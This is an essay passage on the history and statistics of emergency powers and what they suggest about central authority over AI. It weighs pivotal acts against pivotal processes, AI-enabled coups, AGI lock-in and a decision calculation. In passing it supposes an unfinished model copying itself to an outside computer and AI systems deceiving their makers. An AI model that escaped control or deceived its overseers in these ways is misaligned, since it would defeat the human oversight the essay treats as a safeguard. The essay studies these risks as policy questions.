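In June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and barred her from elected office for six years. The opposition called for mass protests. On June 25, before consulting her cabinet, Gandhi had the president declare an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance".

Indira Gandhi's government detained about 110,000 people without trial and censored the press. Parliament had to approve the emergency declaration, and did so while many opposition leaders were in jail. Parliament then amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the emergency or her election. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their detention. Officials with quotas to fill sterilized about eight million people in a year, many of whom agreed only under threats to their jobs, housing or rations.

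Inflation and the number of strikes both fell sharply. A good monsoon and policies from the year before the emergency probably caused much of the fall in inflation.

In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election and released most of her opponents. She seems to have expected to win, partly because censorship and frightened officials had kept bad news from her. Hayek and Scott worried that central planners would not know enough, and Gandhi's emergency measures made that problem worse. She lost her seat, her party lost power for the first time since independence, and the emergency ended that March. The next government amended the constitution so that only war, external aggression or armed rebellion could justify a national emergency.

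No Indian government has declared a national emergency since. But the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, note that India imposed its Covid lockdown by executive decree, without a declaration or any role for parliament. They suggest that memories of earlier abuse may have made a formal emergency too unpopular. Making it harder to declare an emergency may lead governments to seek the same powers by other means.

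### Britain in the Second World War

Britain's Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in August 1939, about a week before the war began. The act allowed the government to make regulations on almost anything related to the war, and a second act in May 1940 extended this power to everyone's labor and property. Under Regulation 18B, the home secretary detained more than a thousand people without trial, including Oswald Mosley, the leader of Britain's fascists. The government also interned about 27,000 foreigners, many of them Jewish refugees from Hitler, and shut down the Communist newspaper for a year and a half.

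The courts did little about this. In 1941 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, declined to examine the home secretary's reasons for detaining a man. Voters had no say either, because Parliament postponed the general election every year until 1945.

But members of Parliament kept real power over the government. The 1939 act would expire after a year unless they renewed it, and within months they had forced ministers to redraft Regulation 18B. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, so many of Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's own party abandoned him in a vote that he resigned. Few people now think Britain should have waited for the existential crisis to end before changing its leader.

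The powers also worked. At the height of the war about half of Britain's output went to fighting it, and under rationing many poor people ate better than before.

The government revoked Regulation 18B within days of Germany's surrender. Voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, and the emergency acts expired in February 1946. But Parliament passed new laws to keep the economic controls, and food rationing lasted until 1954. Wartime identity cards were also still in use in 1950, when a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges complained that the police were using a wartime law for routine checks, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

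Governments do not always keep emergency powers, as Britain shows, but Northern Ireland, also part of the United Kingdom, kept its own for half a century. In 1922, during severe violence, its parliament passed a Special Powers Act that allowed internment without trial. The act was supposed to last a year, but parliament renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 1933. It stayed in force until 1973. One party governed Northern Ireland for nearly all of that time and used the act mainly against the Catholic minority, who had little chance of voting that party out.

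| Case | Who declared the emergency | Limits | What the powers achieved | Whether and why they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome before Sulla | The Senate and a consul, who gave the power to someone else | A stated task and six months | A single command in major wars | Yes; dictators finished the task or ran out of time |
| Sulla and Caesar | Each in effect appointed himself | None that anyone could enforce | Victory over rivals; new laws | Sulla resigned; assassins killed Caesar |
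| Weimar Germany | The president, with a minister's signature | A parliamentary veto, which he could evade by dissolving parliament | Survival in 1923; little economic relief after 1930 | Only through defeat in war |
| India, 1975–77 | The president, on the prime minister's advice | Approval by parliament; the courts gave way | Fewer strikes; some help with inflation | Yes; Gandhi called an election and lost |
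| Britain, 1939–45 | Parliament, at the government's request | Yearly renewal; Parliament could remove the prime minister | Mobilization for a war that Britain won | Detention ended in 1945; some economic controls lasted for years |

A time limit alone explains little about the outcomes, since the Enabling Act had one too. Whether someone outside the executive could still remove the leader mattered more. The Reichstag lost that power when Hindenburg dissolved it, and Indian voters regained it only because Indira Gandhi misjudged how they would vote.

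### How often democracies erode under an emergency

A few famous cases cannot show how often emergency powers go wrong. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It matched records of declared emergencies to democracy scores from the Varieties of Democracy project, which surveys more than 3,000 experts. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) had put the figure at 59%. That estimate took account of other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

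How much a 75% increase matters in practice depends on how often democracies erode anyway. Good Authority reports 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so if all 54 cases fell within them, the average risk was at least 2.1% a year. More recent V-Dem figures point to a similar rate. Nord and Lindberg (2025) count 64 episodes in 54 countries between 1994 and 2023, and report that 54% of democracies had none. That implies about 117 democracies and a risk of roughly 1.8% a year, or somewhat more because some were not democratic for the whole period.

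If a democracy's risk of erosion is 2% in an ordinary year, a 75% increase raises it to 3.5%, and a 59% increase raises it to 3.2%. At 3.5%, there would be about one extra case of erosion for every 67 years that democracies spend under an emergency. Most emergencies in a democracy would therefore end without serious damage, but the risk accumulates in long ones. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of erosion would be about 18% without an emergency and 30% with one that lasted throughout.

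Good Authority reports that 86% of the periods of democratic decline that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether emergency powers save lives. They scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so, including power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media. They then compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the type of disaster and the number of people it affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power, and the power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this.

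The result is more about constitutions than emergencies, because it was much the same whether or not the government had declared one. If the extra powers were causing deaths, the harm should be greater when a declaration allowed governments to use them. Bjørnskov and Voigt think governments exploit disasters for their own purposes, but another explanation may be that badly run countries tend to have constitutions that give their leaders a lot of power. They checked that disaster-prone countries had not simply written more permissive constitutions, but that check doesn't rule out this explanation.

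In their research on terrorism, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that states of emergency were associated with more repression and more subsequent attacks. The additional attacks cast doubt on whether emergency powers work, but governments may declare emergencies when they have good reason to expect further attacks. Their book *State of Emergency* finds that countries take longer to return to normal when the executive has more power to gain from an emergency. This is the closest statistical evidence that emergency powers become entrenched.

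The effect of an emergency on democracy also seems to depend partly on its cause. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democracy tended to decline after emergencies over man-made domestic events, but not after those over natural disasters. Abuse was less likely where there was an independent high court, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency provisions had suitable safeguards. In *Deterring Dictatorship*, which didn't look specifically at emergencies, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020) similarly found that democracies with stronger constraints on the executive were less likely to start becoming autocratic. Those with durable judicial constraints were more likely to survive as democracies if they did.

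Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of their research describes three ways in which emergencies weakened democracy there: formal emergency powers, other laws with much the same effect, and talk of urgency that made drastic measures seem necessary. Hungary's government declared successive emergencies over migration, Covid and the war in Ukraine, and gained powers unrelated to the crisis at hand. They chose these countries because their democracies had declined, so the comparison can show how leaders misuse emergencies, but not how often. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

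### Whether emergencies cause the decline

The biggest problem with all this evidence is that governments do not declare emergencies at random. A coup attempt or a wave of riots can damage a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. A leader who wants to become a dictator may declare one as part of that plan. In both cases, researchers would find emergencies and democratic decline together even if the emergency powers had no effect.

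An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 country-years belong to fragile democracies, which have a 6% chance of eroding each year, and 800 to healthy ones, which have a 1% chance. Fragile democracies spend 30% of their time under an emergency and healthy ones 10%, and emergencies do not themselves raise the risk of erosion. Emergencies then cover 60 fragile years and 80 healthy ones, and the average risk is 3.1% in those years and 1.8% in the rest. A researcher who could not tell fragile democracies from healthy ones would find erosion 73% more likely under an emergency, almost exactly the published result.

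There is some reason to expect a pattern like this. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) predicts that declarations will be most common in states between established democracy and strong autocracy, where institutions are often weaker. Lührmann and Rooney could adjust for national income, but not for leaders' secret intentions, which no dataset records. In their 2019 abstract, they call an emergency "a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy" and say it may also speed up the decline.

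Peltz's finding about natural disasters fits this explanation. If emergency powers were dangerous whatever the cause of the emergency, they should also have done damage after floods and earthquakes, when governments have fewer opponents to blame. But emergencies after floods are often short and local, so they may give governments less power.

In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had already been weakening the courts and the press for years before the failed coup of 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, as Good Authority reports. It also replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one while political activity was restricted. Erdoğan might have done all this without emergency powers, but it would probably have been slower and harder.

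Covid came closer to a natural experiment, because it reached almost every country within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 99 governments that had declared an emergency by May 10, 2020. They found that the political advantages of declaring one explained the decision better than public health did, and that many governments used the pandemic as an excuse to restrict the media. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (April 2020), Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline.

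The pandemic caused less general democratic decline than expected. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* cites assessments that it did not lead to further autocratization in 2020 and had only a limited effect on the global trend in 2021. Many governments took exceptional powers at once and most democracies survived, which is probably the best evidence against a simple version of the objection that emergency powers harm democracy. The pandemic did worsen existing problems in some countries, which fits the view that emergency powers are most dangerous where democracy is already weak.

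### Emergencies that did some good

Many pandemic powers also ended. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 allowed the government to close premises and detain people who might be infectious, and most of its temporary provisions expired after two years as planned. Spain's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the government had declared the wrong kind of emergency for its first lockdown. People in most democracies can again travel and meet as they like. Lockdowns were expensive and affected nearly everyone, so governments had their own reasons to lift them.

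The legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos go further and argue that emergency powers can sometimes bring about lasting improvements. Traditionally, governments should use these powers only to restore things to how they were before the crisis. Chachko and Linos think governments no longer follow this rule in economic, health and energy crises, when legislatures are often deadlocked. In *Emergency Powers for Good*, they propose a test that courts could apply to measures meant to change society permanently.

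In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos argue that an emergency measure needs broad support across parties and institutions, must not burden vulnerable groups unfairly, even indirectly, and must have a time limit. Of three American cases, they approve only George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008, which the president-elect and the leaders of both parties supported, though Congress had not explicitly authorized it. Joe Biden's student loan forgiveness and Donald Trump's border wall do not meet their conditions. In the European Union, they examined emergency measures that had won unanimity or overwhelming majorities among 27 governments.

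Critics object that fear can produce a false consensus. The Enabling Act, for example, passed with more than four-fifths of the vote. Chachko and Linos reply that their rule against discrimination is meant to catch such cases. They also intend the test only for stable democracies with active courts, which Germany no longer was by March 1933. This limit makes their proposal safer but less useful, because Peltz found abuse least likely in those countries anyway. Britain, the most encouraging historical case, would fail part of the test because internment fell heavily on refugees, even though the main parties governed together and agreed on the need for emergency powers.

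Still, Chachko and Linos make a good case that emergency action can be legitimate. A government with wide support, working courts and a deadline is in a very different position from Indira Gandhi's in 1975.

### How far the record applies to AI

An emergency authority that must stay until the danger from AI is over has a task as hard to complete as restoring the Roman Republic, especially if its own officials decide when the danger has passed. Britain's experience suggests that an AI emergency would be safer if a legislature could replace the people in charge without first proving that the danger was over. India's experience suggests that the people in charge should want a free press for their own benefit.

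Emergency powers have done the most political damage when governments used them to jail opponents, censor the press and suspend parliaments. A limit on large training runs requires none of those things, but the proposal by Scher and colleagues to restrict research and interview scientists is closer to those abuses. AI restrictions might also last longer than lockdowns, because they would directly affect a few companies and researchers, while most voters would hardly notice them.

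It is less clear whether an AI emergency would be more like a flood or a coup attempt. A misaligned superintelligence would not be a political party that a government could ban. But officials could treat foreign laboratories or dissenting researchers as enemies, which would make an AI emergency more like the man-made kind that Peltz associates with decline.

*Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* describes leaving emergencies to states and localities as the safest option for democracy. Local control can work for a flood, but it is harder to apply to AI, because a state that banned dangerous training could do nothing about a data center across the border.

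Two safeguards that helped past democracies might also fail. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and ordered soldiers to take over parliament. The attempt collapsed overnight because crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. A leader who gave orders to AI systems might not face that hesitation, unless the systems' makers had built them to refuse. Countries have also recovered from dictatorship with outside help. Nord and Lindberg report that democracy returned after 54% of the breakdowns since 1994, and that international pressure seems to have mattered in many cases. If a world authority held power, there would be no outside country to apply that pressure.

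These differences limit how much the statistics can help estimate q, the chance that a central plan adds some other permanent disaster. Suppose emergencies cause all of the extra erosion that Lührmann and Rooney found. Ten years under a state of emergency would then add about 12 percentage points to a country's risk of erosion. If 86% of those cases ended in collapse and 46% of the collapses had not yet been reversed, the added risk of a lasting loss of democracy would be about 5 points. That figure is for one country, and many of those dictatorships will presumably end someday. The historical risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny therefore looks much smaller, although past dictators did not have superintelligence to help them stay in power.

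The record contains even less evidence about the benefits. No government has declared an emergency because of a real prospect of human extinction within months. Britain in 1940 feared invasion, and Rome after Cannae feared Hannibal, but other societies would have survived either defeat. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have come closest, and President Kennedy managed it in thirteen days without taking new powers at home. The record also cannot include a case in which people refused to grant emergency powers and everyone died, because nobody would have been left to record it. Past abuses are good evidence of how leaders behave with exceptional power, but they cannot settle whether granting that power would be worth the risk if extinction were a real prospect.

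## Does acute danger require central authority?

A danger that leaves people only minutes to act doesn't necessarily require one authority to decide what they do. When a hospital patient's heart stops, the nearest nurse starts chest compressions within seconds without asking permission. More patients would die if nurses had to wait for the hospital's director. Nurses can act on their own because doctors debated the procedure years earlier, wrote it down and made the staff practice it.

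Supporters of urgent, centralized AI planning argue that because people must act soon, a small authority should choose the action. For that to follow, they have to show that nobody else could act in time, or that others would act worse.

### Deliberating before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a social theorist at Harvard, has long argued that emergencies leave more room for thought than governments admit. She gave a lecture called *Thinking in an Emergency* in 1994 and published a book with the same title in 2011. In an interview with David Johnson for the *Boston Review*, she called thinking and emergency action "deeply compatible", because people can deliberate in advance and build their conclusions into laws and procedures. For example, a surgeon in a crisis may have to improvise one step out of ten but has already rehearsed the rest.

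Scarry contrasts two ways of preparing for nuclear war. Swiss law required people to build a fallout shelter at home or pay for a place in a public one, and about 80% of voters backed the policy in 2003. The United States spent its shelter money on the president and Congress. But a Christian Century review of the book notes that even the president could reach the Mount Weather bunker only if other drivers pulled over, which the government has never rehearsed with them.

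Some governments and researchers are preparing for AI emergencies in this way. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its general emergency system to advanced AI. That system has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper suggests borrowing from AI companies' safety policies, under which a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides beforehand which safeguards each level of danger requires. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd recommends agreeing on red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* argues for starting early because the public would demand action after an AI disaster, and a government with nothing prepared might choose something harmful, such as restricting the use of models while companies kept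 training stronger ones.

Scarry's examples are mostly familiar dangers, whereas nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, so nobody can write the whole plan now. Legislators could still decide in advance what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who may order it and who may countermand it. Agreeing on these rules might take years, but officials could then apply them in minutes. Someone who expects superintelligence next spring will reply that it is too late to plan this way.

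### Which habits to keep

One of Scarry's cases suggests that everyday cooperation can prepare people for dangers that nobody can rehearse. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, people poured in from other Japanese communities to help clear the rubble. Scarry credits the country's 300,000 neighborhood associations. Their members had never practiced for an earthquake, but they were used to working together from sweeping their streets and looking after children and old people.

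Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, generalized this point in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), which she wrote for people who were exhausting themselves over AI risk. She thinks the right sacrifices depend on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Someone with five hours to solve a problem might skip sleep, but someone with a year should not. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because the money will certainly help. People who know less about what will help should mostly keep their general abilities, even in a short emergency, because those are more likely to be useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

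Salamon thought the maps for AI safety were poor. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, but she wrote that her conclusion depended more on the maps than on the timing. She wanted to keep abilities such as honesty under pressure, well-founded trust in what other people say, scientific skill and practice at getting things done in groups.

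Her advice was for individuals, but it carries over to governments fairly well. Courts, a free press and independent laboratories give a country general abilities too, since they catch mistakes that nobody predicted. A government might reasonably do without some of them for a few months if it knew exactly how to align a superintelligence, but otherwise it would be giving up its best means of finding out how.

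One reader of Salamon's post admitted to being drawn to emergencies because every move in them seems forced, so there is no need to weigh alternatives. The same reader noticed that anyone who convinces others of an emergency can quickly get a lot of work out of them. These are reasons to check whether the moves in the AI emergency really are forced, though they don't show that the emergency is false.

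### One act or many

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity has to change course drastically, but he doesn't want one actor to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he distinguishes the result from how people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

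Critch thinks a process would be safer than a single pivotal act because it would not change the whole world at once. It might also be easier. A laboratory known to be planning a pivotal act would frighten its rivals into trying to beat it. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to destroy other companies' property across national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal the AGI on a thumb drive. Yudkowsky had argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critch agrees, and sees this as a reason not to trust any single actor to stop the others.

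Yudkowsky replied to Critch by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. Another reader asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and located a rogue AI in China. These questions matter because many institutions could build the immune system together and still create a central authority by letting one office decide when to use it. A pivotal process stays distributed only if control stays divided after the system is built.

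Another reply is that a "safer" policy can be less likely to cause a disaster itself but still raise the overall chance of one. Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests, which prevented harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by leaving people untested. A cautious AI project that had to consult a dozen governments might likewise do no damage itself but lose to a reckless one. Critch claims only that a pivotal process is a better bet, not that it would succeed. His case is convincing against a laboratory that plans to act alone, but he gives little evidence that many institutions could finish in time. The phase-out of CFCs was a pivotal process, and it took decades.

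### Who should judge extreme risks

Cremer and Kemp object to small authorities on different grounds. They want people who study extreme risks to count "response risk", the danger that responding to a threat will itself do great harm. Their main example is nuclear weapons. Because war might come without warning, the United States let one person order a nuclear attack, and Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The government also kept a great deal about the weapons secret. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the country became less democratic and not necessarily safer. They add that disaster researchers regard mass panic as a myth but find that elites do panic. This undercuts the argument that elites should have control because the public can't be trusted to stay calm.

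They offer three reasons for democratic judgment:

- Everyone would bear the risk, so anyone who wants to exclude some people from the decision needs a compelling argument for it.
- Diverse groups make better decisions. Cremer and Kemp cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones.
- Voters act as a fail-safe. They rarely tolerate policies that might kill a large share of them, and democracies have a good record of preventing famine.

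The second reason is weaker for AI than it looks. In Hong and Page's model, everyone can recognize a better solution once somebody finds it. Alignment researchers often can't, because a system that has learned to deceive its makers may pass the same tests as a safe one. A more diverse group would still help expose bad assumptions, but the model doesn't guarantee that it would reach a better answer.

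The third reason is stronger, and it isn't always an argument for inaction. Cremer and Kemp note that many experts complain that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They also ask why scholars who think new technology is so dangerous seldom consider stopping it. If the public is more cautious than the people who run AI projects, a small authority could easily take more risk than voters would.

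Cremer and Kemp would have deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens approve proposals for reducing extreme risks before they are carried out. An assembly could not review a proposal while an AI was copying itself out of a data center, but it could decide beforehand how much risk is worth taking for which benefits. That question is about values, so experts have no special claim to answer it.

### Replies in favor of a single authority

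Supporters of a central plan can answer that developers in a race gain by defecting. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares AI development to a race through a minefield, as van der Merwe and Stafforini report in their newsletter. In the baseline of a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before its follower overtakes it. That figure depends mostly on how fast the follower is assumed to catch up, and Scher and colleagues guessed about six months for China. On either estimate, a year of public debate could use up the whole lead.

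The incentive to defect may also grow with the danger. According to a summary of the philosopher Toby Ord's views in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a company whose AI began to improve itself could turn a one-year lead into the equivalent of many years. But Ord also expects the United States and China to find agreement easier once existing systems make the danger visible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when each country would pause out of self-interest, depending on how far ahead it is and how likely a catastrophe is. In the model, pausing becomes the best choice even for the leading country above a certain level of risk.

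The race is a good argument for common rules and inspectors, but a weaker one for a single decision-maker. A national authority can stop domestic companies from racing each other, but it can't stop foreign companies, and a government project might make those companies hurry.

Some information, such as instructions for making a pathogen or the weights of a model that could design one, is also too dangerous to publish, even so that a citizens' assembly can examine it. But several people with different loyalties can see it without making it public. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he wants developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get, and sets an "extremely high bar" for hiding a program from the legislature. Giving a few cleared legislators and outside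 scientists access and veto power would add little risk of a leak.

The hardest reply to answer is that without a central authority, AI would be left to a few companies, which are already a concentrated power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could use their most advanced systems internally and acquire intelligence capabilities and cyberweapons like a state's, but without democratic checks. A government that came to depend on such a company might lose control of its own operations even if nobody planned it. Todd worries that a company could start an intelligence explosion in secret, because it has no duty to tell the government what its models can do. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores the extreme possibility that AGI might concentrate the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break.

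Anyone who opposes a central plan because it concentrates power should therefore want checks on the companies too. But a government that took over the leading laboratory would control its machines as well as an army and a police force. Dividing control would address both dangers, as long as the division is real. States have long split their armed forces into rival organizations to make coups harder, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that the same method works for AI only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, five agencies with separate vetoes would offer little protection if they all relied on one company's cloud.

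### When domination becomes an existential loss

Abusive rule is an existential loss only if nobody can ever end it, and no ruler so far has made their rule permanent. Dictators eventually die, and while they live they need soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders or rebel.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* observes that a traditional coup takes many human conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might manage alone. This danger doesn't depend on misalignment, because an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would be more useful to them in a coup than one with its own goals. After the coup, the ruler could also rely less on police and soldiers, although *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that the ruler would then depend on AI agents and the companies supplying them, and might have reason to fear both.

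In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how such rule could outlast its founders. Human institutions drift because people die, and their successors forget or reinterpret the original aims. An AGI could store its instructions exactly, make copies of itself and correct any copy that had changed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any well-specified goal for millions or even trillions of years, if a large enough share of the world's powers agreed to set them up and equipped them to defend themselves against outside threats. That condition is hard to meet today, but a world authority with a monopoly on advanced AI might come close to meeting it, whatever its founders intended.

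Concentrated power doesn't have to lead to permanent abuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why every means of correcting it fails. Most arguments about AI-enabled coups do more to explain how someone could seize power than why they would keep it permanently, so the chance of permanent abuse should be well below the chance of abuse.

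*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines the suggestion that we solve alignment now and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence. Many problems probably could wait, but the question of who controls the superintelligence can't, because whoever controls it will decide whether anyone may reopen that question.

### A calculation

The earlier comparison of q with r × p left out time. Suppose people can adopt a central plan now or deliberate for t months and adopt a better one. Let h be the monthly risk of catastrophe while they deliberate, and f the chance that a plan fails. Failure counts as a total loss. Let q be the chance that a working plan leads to permanent abusive rule, and L the loss from such rule as a share of a total loss. The subscript 0 marks the plan adopted now, and 1 marks the later plan.

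Loss from acting now = f₀ + (1 − f₀)q₀L

Loss from waiting = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ × [1 − f₁ − (1 − f₁)q₁L]

The term (1 − h)ᵗ is the chance of surviving the wait, and the bracket is the share of value people can expect to keep after adopting the later plan.

With the illustrative values h = 0.5%, t = 12, f₀ = 20%, f₁ = 12%, q₀ = 10%, q₁ = 4% and L = 0.8, acting now loses 26.4% and waiting loses 19.8%. The two losses are equal when h is about 1.2% a month, or nearly 14% over the year. If Amodei's upper figure of a 25% chance of catastrophe were spread evenly over five years, h would be about 0.5%. If it all fell within the next year, h would be 2.4%, and acting now would be better.

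| Change to the example | Acting now loses | Waiting loses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 19.8% | Wait |
| Monthly risk is 2% | 26.4% | 33.2% | Act now |
| Deliberation takes 36 months | 26.4% | 28.9% | Act now |
| Deliberation doesn't make the plan more likely to work (f₁ = 20%) | 26.4% | 27.1% | Act now |
| Deliberation doesn't make abuse less likely (q₁ = 10%) | 26.4% | 23.8% | Wait |
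| Permanent abusive rule counts as no loss (L = 0) | 20.0% | 17.1% | Wait |
| Temporary measures halve the monthly risk | 26.4% | 17.3% | Wait |

So the case for waiting in this example depends more on whether deliberation produces a workable plan than on whether it prevents tyranny. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar point about pauses in AI development: if safety research makes no progress during a pause, the pause only adds exposure to existing dangers.

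In the formulas, a plan ends the outside risk as soon as people adopt it, but no real plan would work that fast. If both plans took the same six months to work, both losses would rise but the break-even h would not change. But if a central authority took longer to set up than the alternative, it would lose some of the advantage of acting now.

The calculation so far is about when to act rather than who should decide. Suppose people could act now under divided authority, with the same 20% chance of failure but only a 4% chance of permanent abuse. They would lose 22.6%, which is less than the loss under a single authority at any value of h. At a monthly risk of 2%, it is also less than the loss from waiting. Even if there were no time to wait, the case for a single authority would still require showing that dividing authority makes the plan noticeably more likely to fail. In this example, the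 chance of failure with divided authority would have to rise from 20% to about 24% before a single authority was the better choice.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) addresses a related problem, when to launch superintelligence. It counts only the interests of people alive now, and the main harm it attributes to waiting is that about 170,000 people die of ordinary causes each day. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would give them 1,400. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. Waiting can raise it further. By his simplest formula, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year, the best delay is about two and a half years, by which time the risk is below 4%. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI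 and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the real system.

In both Bostrom's models and the calculation above, a delay is worthwhile only while safety improves fast enough, but they include different losses. His models have no term for permanent abusive rule, and a tyranny that kept everyone healthy for centuries would do well on life expectancy alone. He discusses that danger separately, warning that a pause that exempted national security could move AI into the military and make a coup more likely, and that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He is more comfortable with a leading developer that uses its own lead to work on safety, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and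 calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even if people knew the risks perfectly, they would want different launch dates. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. If a small authority chose the date, its members' age and health might affect how much risk everyone else had to take.

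## When may an existential threat override deliberation?

People who disagree about how much risk to accept must still decide when an official may act without waiting for them. The answer should depend on what the official wants to do, so it helps to compare two hypothetical measures, one small and one very large.

In the small case, a company is training a new model when an unfinished version copies itself to a computer outside the company's control. No law covers this, so the president uses emergency authority to halt that training run for 90 days while inspectors find out what happened. The halt doesn't stop the company's other work or anyone else's.

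In the large one, the government takes over the leading laboratories and secretly builds superintelligence itself. It forbids anyone else, at home or abroad, from training advanced models. The project has no end date.

Several legal scholars have written about when governments may take measures like these, mostly with wars and terrorism in mind. Rita Floyd, who studies international security at the University of Birmingham, has developed the most detailed moral test.

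### Three answers from legal theory

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no rule can settle in advance when an emergency exists or what to do about it. Legislators write laws for normal conditions, and a real emergency is one they did not foresee. A constitution can at most indicate who should act. Somebody then has to decide that normal conditions have ended, and Schmitt thought that person holds the real power in the state ("Sovereign is he who decides on the exception").

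Schmitt was right that nobody can foresee every emergency, and superintelligence is a good example. But a rule can limit emergency powers without predicting the emergency. Rome's six-month limit on dictators applied whoever the enemy was, and so did the British Parliament's power to remove a prime minister. Schmitt also focused mainly on who decides, which tells us little about whether the decision is right. On his account, the halt and the exclusive project are equally valid if whoever orders them can enforce the order. He defended a broad reading of the German president's powers under Article 48, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

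His earlier book *Dictatorship* (1921) is more useful here because it distinguishes a commissarial dictator, who suspends the constitution to save it, from a sovereign dictator, who uses the crisis to create a new order. Cincinnatus fits the first description and Sulla the second. The halt would leave the political order as it was, whereas the exclusive project would probably replace it.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule assume that governments often have to trade liberty for security. They argue that in an emergency, judges and legislators should mostly leave that trade to the executive, which can act quickly, keep secrets and learn more about the threat. They accept that presidents can choose badly, but think judges who know less would be unlikely to choose better. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that law does little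 to restrain modern presidents, and that the main restraints are elections and public opinion.

This is a reasonable argument for letting the president order the halt, since no court could interpret a training log over a weekend. It is less convincing as an argument for a general AI policy, because the companies usually know more about their models than the government does, as Anthropic may have in the dispute over Fable. The exclusive project raises a bigger problem, because a government with the only superintelligence might depend much less on public opinion, the one restraint that Posner and Vermeule still rely on.

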